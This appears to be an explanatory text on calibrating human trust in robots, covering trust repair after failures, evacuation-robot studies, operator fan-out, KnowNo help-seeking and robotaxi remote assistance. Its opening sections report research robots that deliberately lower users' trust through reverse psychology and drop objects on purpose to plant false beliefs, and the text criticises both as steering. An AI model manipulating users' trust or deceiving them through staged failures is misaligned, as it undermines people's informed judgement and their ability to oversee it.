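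Critics can object that a robot which chooses its actions for their effect on someone's trust is manipulating that person. It steers the user's judgement in the direction that the designer's reward favours, usually without telling them. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows how this can arise. People often assume that a robot's actions make sense given its goal, and a robot that accounts for this assumption can exploit it to pursue its own objective more efficiently. The effect is not always harmful, though. In the paper's experiment, accounting for the assumption made the robot communicate more through its actions and increased people's involvement.

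More troublingly, simulated robots have manipulated users' trust. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo and Shi (2021) compared the assumption that users ignore advice from a robot they distrust with the assumption that they do the opposite. Under the second assumption, the robot deliberately lowered the user's trust to exploit this contrary reaction. *ToP-ToM* (2023) reports similar tactics in a simulated game when the robot's only aim was team performance. In both cases, the researchers responded by also rewarding the robot for maintaining trust. This discourages reverse psychology, but the robot still manages the user's trust and now has a reason to raise it too far.

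A defender of such adaptation can reply that informing people differs from steering them. Any honest display affects trust, and nobody would call it manipulation if a robot arm reported that its grip was weak. Informing means giving users accurate evidence about the robot and letting them decide, while steering means choosing what they see or experience for its effect on their behaviour, whether or not it gives them an accurate picture. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the evidence is accurate and whether the tactic would still work if the user knew the reason for it.

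| Behaviour | Accurate evidence? | Would it work if the user knew why? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing thermal images to someone who agrees too readily | Yes | Yes |
| Moving bottles before a glass that the robot can handle | Yes, but it says little about glasses | Probably |
| Hiding the images to keep trust high | Nothing false, but incomplete | Probably not |
| Keeping a driver unsure whether the car will yield | No, the car hides its intentions | Perhaps |
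| Dropping bottles on purpose | No | No |

Disclosure is not enough, as the merging car example shows. A driver who knows that the car is designed to be unpredictable may still give way, because they cannot tell what it will do.

Deliberate failure is the hardest case for the defender, because its purpose is good. The robot's goal, like the user's, is to keep the glass intact, and the user ends up rightly unwilling to let the robot take it. Chen and colleagues' arm also had no voice to warn the user. But the user makes this decision because of a false belief about the bottles, which the robot can in fact pick up. By the defender's own distinction, that is steering, so the objection succeeds here.

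The false belief also leads to disuse, because a user who thinks the robot drops bottles will start moving them by hand. Well-calibrated trust would be high for bottles and low for glasses, but the planner represents trust as a single number, so it can only lower both together. Chen and colleagues also assumed that users do not expect the robot to deceive them. A user who discovered the deception would no longer know which failures were real, and the model's predictions about how failures affect trust would no longer apply.

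The robot could have informed the user without speaking, by stopping in front of the glass and waiting. It could even drop a bottle, provided the user knew this was a demonstration. A designer can build this into the planner by removing deliberate failure from the robot's actions and adding the option of leaving an object for the user. Under Chen and colleagues' rewards, leaving the glass would score 0, compared with an average of −7.8 for trying to pick it up.

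## Keeping reliance right after the robot fails

A robot can avoid a failure by leaving the wine glass for its user, but it will eventually drop something, lose its way or ask for help at a bad moment. The user will then have to decide whether to keep relying on it. Giving up on a reliable arm after one drop would be disuse, but relying on it as before would be misuse if the drop came from a new fault.

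### Telling users about limits in advance

In 2019, two driving-simulator experiments in Germany measured how trust changes when an automated car reaches its limits. The car drove itself along a motorway and overtook slower traffic while the participant played a game on a tablet. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtake.

One experiment varied what 47 drivers knew beforehand. Some learned that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they experienced the resulting emergency stop in a practice drive. The others knew only that the car had a safe mode. Midway through the main drive, the car malfunctioned for about half of each group and stopped by itself at the side of the road.

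| Average trust | Before the malfunction | Just after | After the next overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed drivers (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Uninformed drivers (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |

The dip in trust was statistically significant for the uninformed drivers but not for the informed ones. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two dips, and the groups were very small. The informed drivers had also rehearsed the stop, which may have helped more than the explanation did. Even among the drivers who had neither the explanation nor the rehearsal, trust had almost recovered after one more uneventful manoeuvre.

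Hearing about the malfunction did not significantly lower drivers' initial trust (5.19 for informed drivers, 5.33 for the rest). That should reassure carmakers who worry that mentioning malfunctions will put people off, but it is a problem for calibration, because someone who has just learned that a white lorry can stop the car has a reason to trust it a little less.

The other experiment, with 31 people, included planned requests for the driver to take over. Trust dipped from 5.52 to 5.28 after the first request and returned to 5.52 once the car was driving again. It fell again after a later request and had not recovered by the end of the drive. Neither experiment tested whether advance information protects trust when the car hands back control, because this one did not vary the information and the one that did had no takeover requests.

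### When warnings pile up

Repeated warnings during a task can lose their effect. In Desai and colleagues' slalom runs, each warning came too late to prevent the wrong turn it announced, but early enough for the participant to take over before the next wrong turn. Kaniarasu and colleagues found that, when participants switched modes after a warning, they took longer to respond to the latest warning the more warnings they had heard since their last switch (a correlation of 0.48).

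False alarms often make people slower to respond, but all of these warnings were true. Kaniarasu and colleagues think people become slower to attend to alarms that repeat. Alternatively, people who are reluctant to switch may both receive more warnings and take longer to respond to each. The analysis covered only about 30 switches, too few to show which explanation is right.

The researchers suggest that a robot could use the number of unanswered warnings and the delay before a response as signs of falling trust. But participants who accumulated warnings also spent more time in autonomous mode, so a long delay could equally mean that the user has stopped supervising. In either case, repeating the warning is unlikely to help. A designer could instead make the robot slow down after a second unanswered warning and stop after a third.

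### Handing over during a failure

A handover works only if the user has time to take control and knows enough about the situation to do the right thing. The robot also needs a safe fallback in case the user does nothing.

The time needed is easy to underestimate because it includes noticing that something is wrong. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) pilot-tested several ways for a simulated guide robot to fail in a maze. They had to discard most of these failures because participants took too long to realise the robot had failed. Some spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except near the exit. When the robot kept driving into a wall, participants did not understand that it was stuck. An experienced operator would probably notice sooner, since these participants had no idea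 what the robot normally did.

Even an attentive person can have too little time to react. In the 1.4-second simulator emergency summarised in *Buzz Buzz*, drivers who were already steering by hand crashed about a fifth of the time.

Suppose a car at 75 mph detects a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the driver needs five seconds to put down a phone, look up and work out what is wrong, the car will travel about 168 metres before the driver reacts. Hard braking would take about another 80 metres. A car that braked by itself at once would stop with about 70 metres to spare. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the car should start braking before it asks the driver to take over, and continue until the driver has done so.

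A driver who is ready to act may still not know what to do. In the 47-person driving experiment, a beep sounded every minute, and participants had to look at the road and touch the wheel. A driver can pass this check without noticing the lorry ahead. A handover message should therefore name the problem ("stopped car in your lane") instead of just telling the driver to take over.

The simulated car's fallback was to signal, slow down and stop at the side of the road. For a robot arm, the equivalent is often to hold still, though an arm holding hot tea over someone's lap should move the tea away first. The fallback has to work without the part that failed, so an arm that has lost its camera needs another way to find a safe place for the cup.

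### How different failures affect reliance

Some failures lower people's confidence in a robot more than others. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

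The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure immediately followed by a success. The table gives the average change in score from before that video to after it.

| What the arm did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
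| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

Participants who saw only a success raised their scores by 1.31. The differences among the five failures narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, so they are weak evidence. In Robinette and colleagues' mazes, it made no significant difference whether the robot wandered before finding the exit or stopped in the wrong place. But both of those were navigation failures, while Violette and colleagues compared grip failures with failures to choose the right object.

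Participants' mild reaction to the arm choosing the wrong object is a concern for calibration. They were betting on whether the bottle would end up in the bin, and the arm fails at that whether it throws away the stapler or fumbles the bottle. One participant reasoned that the arm had at least shown it could move things. The thermos result has a simpler explanation, because 42% of those who saw that mistake thought the arm had succeeded. An owner might likewise not notice the mistake in a kitchen until they wanted the thermos.

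Success restored confidence quickly, without any apology. When the arm failed and then succeeded in the same video, the effect on bets did not differ significantly from that of a success with no failure. After two more successful videos, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those whose first video had shown only a failure still scored lower than the others, at 3.88 against 4.58.

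That recovery may have been too quick. An observer who starts out considering every success rate equally likely should put the arm's chance of success at 33% after one failure and at 60% after two subsequent successes. Betting on the robot is then reasonable, but a score near 4 suggests more confidence than three attempts can justify. The participants may have assumed that someone had fixed the arm. They were also watching videos, and someone standing beside the arm might be slower to trust it again.

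In *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* (Morales, Carter and colleagues, 2019), 64 participants stood beside a large two-armed robot and watched it pack groceries. The robot threw a foam potato past some participants and waved a cereal box close to others. It also either crushed a bag of crisps or knocked the whole grocery bag to the floor. At another point, it repeatedly failed to pick up a small box, and the researchers recorded whether the participant helped.

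Of the 32 people who had not yet seen a damaging or threatening failure, 26 (81%) helped, compared with 19 (59%) of the 32 who had. The difference is only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.0497), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. Those who had seen the serious failures also encountered the stuck box at the end of the session instead of the middle, so boredom may explain some of the difference. Nearly half of all participants thought the failures were deliberate.

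Helping meant reaching into the robot's workspace, so someone who stays back after the arm has thrown a potato past them is being sensible, and it would be wrong to call this disuse. Average ratings of overall trust did not differ significantly between failure types, but people who saw the grocery bag fall rated the robot less predictable and less dependable than those who saw only the crisps crushed.

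### Apologies, promises and explanations

Eleven of the 64 users suggested an apology when asked how the grocery robot should recover from an error. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner had already used an online office simulation to test apologies, promises and a reason to follow the robot. The robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a pointless detour. A fire alarm then went off, and the participant had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

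Without any message, 71% followed a robot that had taken the direct route and 24% followed one that had taken the detour. The researchers then tried messages from the robot that had taken the detour:

| Message | On reaching the meeting room | During the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Apology for taking so long | No significant effect | More people followed |
| Promise to be a better guide | No significant effect | More people followed |
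| "This exit is closer" | Not tried | More people followed |
| Empty speech bubble | Not tried | No significant effect |

Messages given during the emergency raised the share of participants who followed the robot to roughly the share who followed a robot that had made no mistake. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" may seem empty because there may never be a next time, whereas a promise about "this time" is a commitment about something already happening. The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies, because early and late apologies did not differ significantly. The analysis also excluded the 29% of participants who failed a check on whether they remembered the message, and those who remembered it may have been the most inclined to act on it.

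None of the three messages gave people a good reason to follow the robot. The apology and the promise came with no change to the robot, and the exit was not closer, as the third message claimed it was. The study shows that a well-timed sentence can change behaviour, which is useful when the sentence is true but dangerous otherwise.

Unlike the other two, an explanation can help the user predict when the failure is likely to happen again. If the robot says, "I took a detour because the east corridor was locked," the user can judge whether the same problem affects the way out. But explanations do not always restore trust. Morales and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a collaborative game, in which a robot's justification for a failure improved ratings of its trustworthiness only when the failure was not very severe.

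The right response also depends on what went wrong. *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) sorts failures into four types. The examples here apply these types to the parcel arm.

| Failure | Example | Suggested responses |
|---|---|---|
| Design: the robot works as intended, but the intention was wrong | The arm pauses so briefly that nobody can check its grip | Redesign, explain, apologise |
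| System: the robot does not work as intended | The arm's software crashes while it is holding a parcel | Fix it, offer an alternative, explain, apologise |
| Expectation: the robot is right, but the user expected something else | The arm stops to recalibrate, and the operator thinks it is broken | Explain, train the user, improve the interaction, apologise |
| User: the person does something they should not | The operator accidentally moves a parcel out of the arm's reach | Train the user, improve the interaction |

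Tolmeijer and colleagues drew on existing research and known cases but did not test whether matching the response to the failure works better than using the same response every time. Distinguishing between failures is still helpful because reliance should fall after an unfixed crash but not after a recalibration that the operator misunderstood.

### Following a robot that has already failed

The office simulation suggests that people readily abandon a robot after one mistake. Yet in the staged fire described earlier, which the same group ran in a real building, almost everyone followed a robot they had seen go wrong. The table compares this result with the simulations.

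| Setting | Relied on the robot after good guidance | Relied on it after poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Online maze, $1 bonus for speed | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Online maze, simulated emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
| Online office, simulated emergency | 71% of 56 | 24% of 58 |
| Real building, staged emergency | 13 of 13 | 27 of 29 |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because most people abandoned the robot in only one setting, the office simulation. In the maze with an emergency, about half did. In the maze with a bonus, most kept using it, although only half still said they trusted it. Some kept using it because they thought poor guidance was better than none, and others did so out of curiosity.

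In the mazes, people were usually right to stop relying on the robot, because it always performed as badly in the second round as in the first. The fall in reliance there was therefore well calibrated. In the office, the robot pointed to a real exit despite its earlier detour, so people lost little whether or not they followed it.

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes the staged fire. A hidden operator drove the robot to the meeting room and, for some participants, made it circle in a nearby room on the way. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. When participants left the meeting room, they found the robot pointing away from both the route they had come by and an emergency exit sign.

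The 27 include people who stood beside the robot without going anywhere. R&D World quotes Robinette as saying that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Wagner and colleagues counted one fewer person leaving, which does not change the conclusion.

In one variation, the robot directed six people to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo, two squeezed past the furniture, two stood with the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers found that only mistakes during the emergency stopped people from following the robot.

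Wagner and colleagues offer several explanations. Participants may have thought that a robot could be bad at finding a meeting room but good at finding an exit. Some said they had not felt in danger, or that they had treated the smoke as part of the experiment. People in emergencies also tend to accept directions. Many participants said they had not noticed the exit sign because they were watching the robot. If so, they never chose between the sign and the robot. The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.

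Not noticing the sign seems to explain more than the other explanations do, because it also fits the simulations. Before each maze, participants had to choose on screen whether to use the robot. In the simulated office, the exit sign was clearly visible on the same screen as the robot. In a smoky hallway, however, a robot waving its arms is much easier to see than a sign. But the researchers did not vary how visible the sign was, and a feeling of safety or a wish to cooperate with the experiment could have produced the same behaviour.

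The trust ratings don't help to choose between these explanations, because most participants seem to have inferred their trust from what they had just done. When asked whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they had.

Later work supports the part of the finding that people follow guide robots in an emergency. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during experiments with 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a real-world evacuation in virtual reality and found that people's choice of exit and trust in the robot closely matched the original. This makes it less likely that people abandoned the robot in the earlier simulations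 only because the building was not real. But neither study describes an earlier mistake by the robot, so they don't show whether people follow a robot they have seen fail.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), designed a virtual-reality experiment in which a robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a simulated shooting, then gives bad advice. Participants first practise leaving by any exit they like, so they know they have a choice. In a comparison group, the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, which shows what people would do without its advice. The researchers report that people behaved much as they had in real-world studies, but give no figures.

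Other people can influence evacuees more than the robot does. In a simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most participants followed a crowd running to a different exit. The high rates of following the robot may therefore apply mainly when there is no one else to follow.

If a guide robot loses track of its position during a fire, it should stop pointing the way and direct people to the exit signs. Its designer should not count on people to remember its earlier mistakes, and a polite warning on the way to the meeting room would probably come too early to have any effect.

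### Repairing the robot or only the trust

Repairing trust is worthwhile when it restores a level of reliance that the robot's current performance justifies. Suppose dust on the camera cuts the parcel arm's success rate with padded envelopes from 95% to 70%. By the earlier formulas, supervising the arm then costs 7.96 cents per envelope, while sorting by hand costs 6 cents. An apology that persuades the operator to go back to supervising adds about 2 cents to the cost of each envelope until someone cleans the camera.

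Once the camera is clean, supervision costs 2.16 cents again. An operator who still sorts by hand wastes nearly 4 cents per envelope and needs evidence that the arm has recovered. An apology like "I'm sorry" doesn't provide any. "The camera was dusty, and a technician has cleaned it" is better, but the arm could still have another fault.

A short supervised trial of ten envelopes would provide stronger evidence than two successes in a row, which satisfied most of the people betting on the robot. An arm that still failed 30% of the time would succeed twice in a row about half the time. It would sort all ten envelopes correctly only about 3% of the time, while a recovered arm would do so about 60% of the time. If the arm makes one mistake in the ten, the operator should extend the trial, since even a recovered arm fails occasionally.

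Sometimes the robot cannot be repaired, and the user needs to rely on it less. If the arm will always drop loose plastic bags, the best response to a dropped bag is a message telling the operator to sort bags by hand and leave the boxes to the arm. The operator may trust the arm less but will use it correctly.

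## Counting the human attention a design needs

An operator needs to be told only once to sort the bags by hand, but most other safeguards keep taking the operator's time. Someone must watch the trial envelopes, respond when the arm requests help and take over when dust settles on the camera. An arm that needs a full-time helper may not be worth having. If twenty arms share one helper, each takes little of that person's time, provided the arms do not all stop at once.

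### What a person in the loop costs

Labour is the easiest cost to work out. At $24 an hour, an operator who spends 30 seconds helping a robot costs 20 cents. The robot is usually idle in the meantime, and it stays idle for longer if the operator is busy with another robot. If an hour of the robot's work is worth $12, a 30-second stop costs 10 cents and a five-minute stop costs a dollar, so a long wait can cost more than the operator's help.

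Interruptions add to the attention a design needs. An operator doing other work has to stop, find out what the robot is facing and later resume that work, so the time it takes to press a button is a poor estimate of the attention a request takes.

### Neglect time and robots per operator

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed ways to measure how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably unattended, and interaction time is how long each intervention takes. Together they give an estimate called fan-out, the number of identical robots that one person can operate. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) states it in a form equivalent to this:

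Robots per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work without help for 10 minutes at a time and each intervention takes 30 seconds, one person can serve 600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 21 robots. By the time the operator has helped the other 20, the first one needs help again. Each robot takes up 30 seconds in every 630, or about 5% of the operator's time. This share is called robot attention demand.

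Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the number to 41. A screen that shows the problem at a glance can therefore help as much as a robot that fails half as often.

One person can handle far fewer robots if they need a lot of steering. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of a search-and-rescue task, estimated that one person could handle 2.30 robots that planned for themselves or 1.66 that did not, which in whole robots means two instead of one. In the SAPS experiment on correcting a pretrained model, users steered the real arm about 45% of the time, which also works out to about two arms per person.

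The parcel operator could use the time a robot leaves free for another task, such as sorting bags, instead of running more robots. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) treated neglect tolerance as a guide to multitasking in general.

### Why simultaneous requests lower the number

Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the formula assumes the operator attends to the robots in sequence and never deals with a false alarm. With 21 robots, the operator has no spare time, and the robots avoid waiting only if their requests for help never overlap. If five stop at once, the last one waits two minutes for its 30 seconds of help.

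A simple queue models what happens when the robots don't take turns. It assumes that robots still average 10 minutes of work and interventions still average 30 seconds, but both times vary at random (following an exponential distribution), and the operator helps robots in the order they stop. The last column adds the operator's wages to the value of the lost work, using the earlier figures of $24 and $12.

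| Robots | Time the operator is busy | Average wait before help | Robots working, on average | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 19 seconds | 9.2 | 60 cents |
| 15 | 67% | 42 seconds | 13.4 | 54 cents |
| 21 | 87% | 95 seconds | 17.4 | 65 cents |
| 30 | 99% | 4.6 minutes | 19.8 | $1.23 |

With 21 robots, a robot waits on average about three times as long for help as the help takes. Of the four options, 15 robots is the cheapest, even though the operator is free for a third of the time. That free time keeps the queue short, so filling it with more robots loses money. Going from 21 robots to 30 adds only about two and a half working robots.

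Experiments have found a similar levelling off. Olsen and Wood developed the measure further in *Fan-out* (2004). *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots in a simulated search task levelled off at about eight, though this number was thought to depend heavily on the task.

Sharing an operator among robots can still save a lot of labour. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided robots that were planning how to reach objects in clutter, either one at a time or four at once. With a limit of five minutes per scene, 20 scenes would take up to 100 minutes of the person's time one by one and up to 25 minutes in groups of four. This saving was calculated from the time limit rather than measured, but the system waited only about 15 seconds on average for the person's input. Planning took slightly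 longer in groups, and fewer attempts succeeded.

The interface also affects how long a request waits for an operator. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared interfaces that remote operators used to help automated vehicles past road works. Requests waited longer when there were more of them. At every number of requests, the wait was shortest with the path planning interface and longest with the trajectory guidance interface.

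*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from tests of one robot, that ten robots learning manipulation tasks would keep a shared operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper notes that these averages put no limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long they might wait. It suggests staggering the robots' schedules and pausing only the robot that needs help. This seems sensible, but nobody has tested it with ten robots.

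### Deciding when to ask

A robot that asks less often shortens the queue but makes more mistakes on its own. Under the expected-cost rule, it should ask when acting alone has a higher expected cost than asking. To apply that rule, it needs a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right, but a language model that plans a robot's actions can assign high confidence to a wrong action.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tackled this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to decide which answers a system cannot yet rule out. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

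1. People collect about 400 example situations like those the robot will meet and label the right next action in each.
2. For each situation, a language model writes four possible actions, labelled A to D. Software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model's probabilities for the five letters serve as its confidence in each option.
3. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.
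4. The software sorts the scores and picks a cut-off, q. For 400 examples and a target of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st smallest score, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot.

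Suppose q is 0.80, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.20. A user tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks. If the model gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the robot keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead without asking.

The right option passed the cut-off in about 85% of the examples, so it should also pass in about 85% of new situations of the same kind. When it passes, it is either the only option left or one the person can choose from the list. For tasks with several steps, the researchers score each example by the model's lowest confidence in any of the right steps.

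The researchers tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, and the other handled objects in an office kitchen. The simpler method in the table adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a set level. The researchers tuned this method to get as many plans right as KnowNo, so the help rates are comparable.

| Robot and method | Target | Plan was right | Task completed | Asked for help |
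|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting, simpler method | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting, no help | – | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met its targets for plans while making fewer requests for help. It still asked at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials, so a person had to be available almost every time. The method keeps the list of options short on average but does not directly limit how often it interrupts people. Ren and colleagues suggest minimising interruptions as future work.

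The method formally guarantees that the robot will complete at least the target share of new tasks. The researchers set the cut-off a little more strictly than in step 4, so that this holds with 99% probability for any one set of examples. The guarantee does not require the language model's confidence to be accurate. A poor model makes the robot ask for help more often rather than make more mistakes. When the researchers replaced the model with GPT-3.5, an older model that was biased towards certain letters, the robot still got 87% of its kitchen plans right but asked for help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%.

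But the guarantee depends on other assumptions. The new situations have to come from the same mix as the examples, so a parcel arm calibrated in spring might miss its target when Christmas parcels arrive. The person has to answer correctly, the language model has to be given an accurate description of the scene, and the robot has to be able to carry out the chosen action. That last condition matters because asking which bowl to pick up doesn't stop the robot from dropping it. The kitchen robot had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%.

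The target is also an average, so a robot could reach 85% by getting nearly every easy instruction right and half of the hard ones wrong. When the model is confident in a single wrong option, the robot acts without asking, and nobody gets a chance to correct it.

The researchers assumed that the person always helps correctly, so they did not measure how long the answers took or how annoying the questions were. Preparing the examples also took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps. Language models have improved a lot since 2023, so a current robot would probably ask less often about instructions with a clear meaning, but no model can tell which of two identical bowls the user has in mind.

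### Approving every plan

A designer can avoid the question of when to ask by having a person approve every plan. Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, using two robot arms that take apart electric-car batteries. The user types what each arm should remove, such as a particular battery cell. A language model produces several candidate lists of parts, adding any screws or cables that must come off first. The same model, with different instructions, then picks a list that follows the rules, and a simple program deletes any part not in the scene. The arms move only after the user has checked the lists and pressed "Go".

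Seven people who had never controlled a robot each gave one instruction per arm, and they approved all 14 plans. They took an average of 198 seconds from the start to pressing "Go", compared with about 300 seconds for an expert who typed in the parts' coordinates. They rated the workload at 15 out of 100 on NASA-TLX, which is very low.

The comparison with the expert is loose because it rests on three runs by one person, and the researchers describe it as context, not a controlled baseline. It also measures only the benefit of automatic planning. To measure the effect of requiring approval, they would have had to let the arms start without waiting for "Go" and compare the times and mistakes.

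The pilot also does not show that approval catches mistakes, because participants never rejected a plan. In a separate test with 600 written requests, the full system got the whole sequence right 82.4% of the time. At that rate, the chance of 14 correct plans in a row is about 7%. The participants may have made easier requests or been lucky, or they may have approved a plan that would have failed under the other test's stricter scoring.

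Roughly one plan in six is wrong, so some kind of check is clearly worthwhile. The system's own checks raised accuracy from 76.1% for a single attempt by the model to 82.4%, but increased the average planning time from 6 seconds to 33. This is computing time, which usually matters less than the same amount of a person's attention, but it can still add to the person's time if they wait for the result.

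The time a person spends on each plan also limits how many robots they can run. If a plan kept the two arms busy for ten minutes and always took 198 seconds to set up, one person could run about four such stations. If the person only had to read and approve a finished plan, and this took 30 seconds, they could run 21, before allowing for queues. Approval therefore suits long plans better than short ones. It also becomes less useful if people start approving plans automatically.

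### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Driverless taxis are the largest test so far of one person serving many robots. The car drives itself and contacts a remote agent when it encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. These agents give advice, which the car can reject, but do not drive the car.

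That is about 43 vehicles per agent. If every car was running, the agents had at most 70 × 60 ÷ 3,000 = 1.4 minutes per vehicle each hour. Waymo does not report how many cars run at once, and if half were parked, the limit would be 2.8 minutes. The number of trips gives a firmer limit. At more than 400,000 trips a week, 70 agents working around the clock had less than 1.8 minutes per trip. These figures measure the time available rather than the time spent, and some of those agents handle collisions and talk to the police instead of advising cars.

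To see what the ratio would allow, suppose each request took an agent 20 seconds. Ignoring queues, the fan-out formula gives 43 cars per agent if each car worked for 14 minutes between requests. Nobody outside the company can say how close the real figure is. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters from seven companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

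The companies did describe what their staff can do, and most gave some figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way latency, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise only | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve or suggest paths | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
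| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, or as a last resort drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Advise; a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road has never left training | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Suggest paths | At worst 333 |

Markey's office treats the differences in latency as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous delay for advice. For a car that has already stopped, a quarter of a second matters much less than the seconds an agent needs to look at the scene or the time the car spends in a queue.

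The vehicle's behaviour while it waits is more important. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora designs its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox's letter, published with Aurora's, describes how Zoox manages the queue itself. The company tracks how busy its agents are and, if necessary, brings in more agents, transfers requests to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service.

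Agents who only answer requests avoid the lapses of attention that come with constant monitoring, but the design then relies on the car to detect when it needs help.

The February ratio is already out of date. By September 2026 Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that the company does not disclose its exact fleet sizes, so there is no way to tell whether each agent now serves more cars or fewer.

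Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that remote interventions per delivery for the Baemin robots in Seoul have fallen to about an eighth of their original level. One operator now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three. Fewer interventions probably don't explain the whole increase. If two or three robots was the limit at first, cutting interventions to an eighth would raise it to between 9 and 17. The interventions may also have become shorter, or the first operators may have had time to spare.

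The headline figure of 99.2% is the share of distance the robots covered without human control. If people also controlled the robots for only 0.8% of the time, one operator could in theory serve 125 of them. But a robot waiting at a crossing takes up an operator's time without covering any distance, so the distance figure understates the attention the robots need.

Rojas also reports that new navigation software cut interventions by a third for Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States. A cut of that size would extend a 10-minute neglect time to 15 minutes and raise the estimate from 21 robots per operator to 31.

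### When every car asks at once

In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

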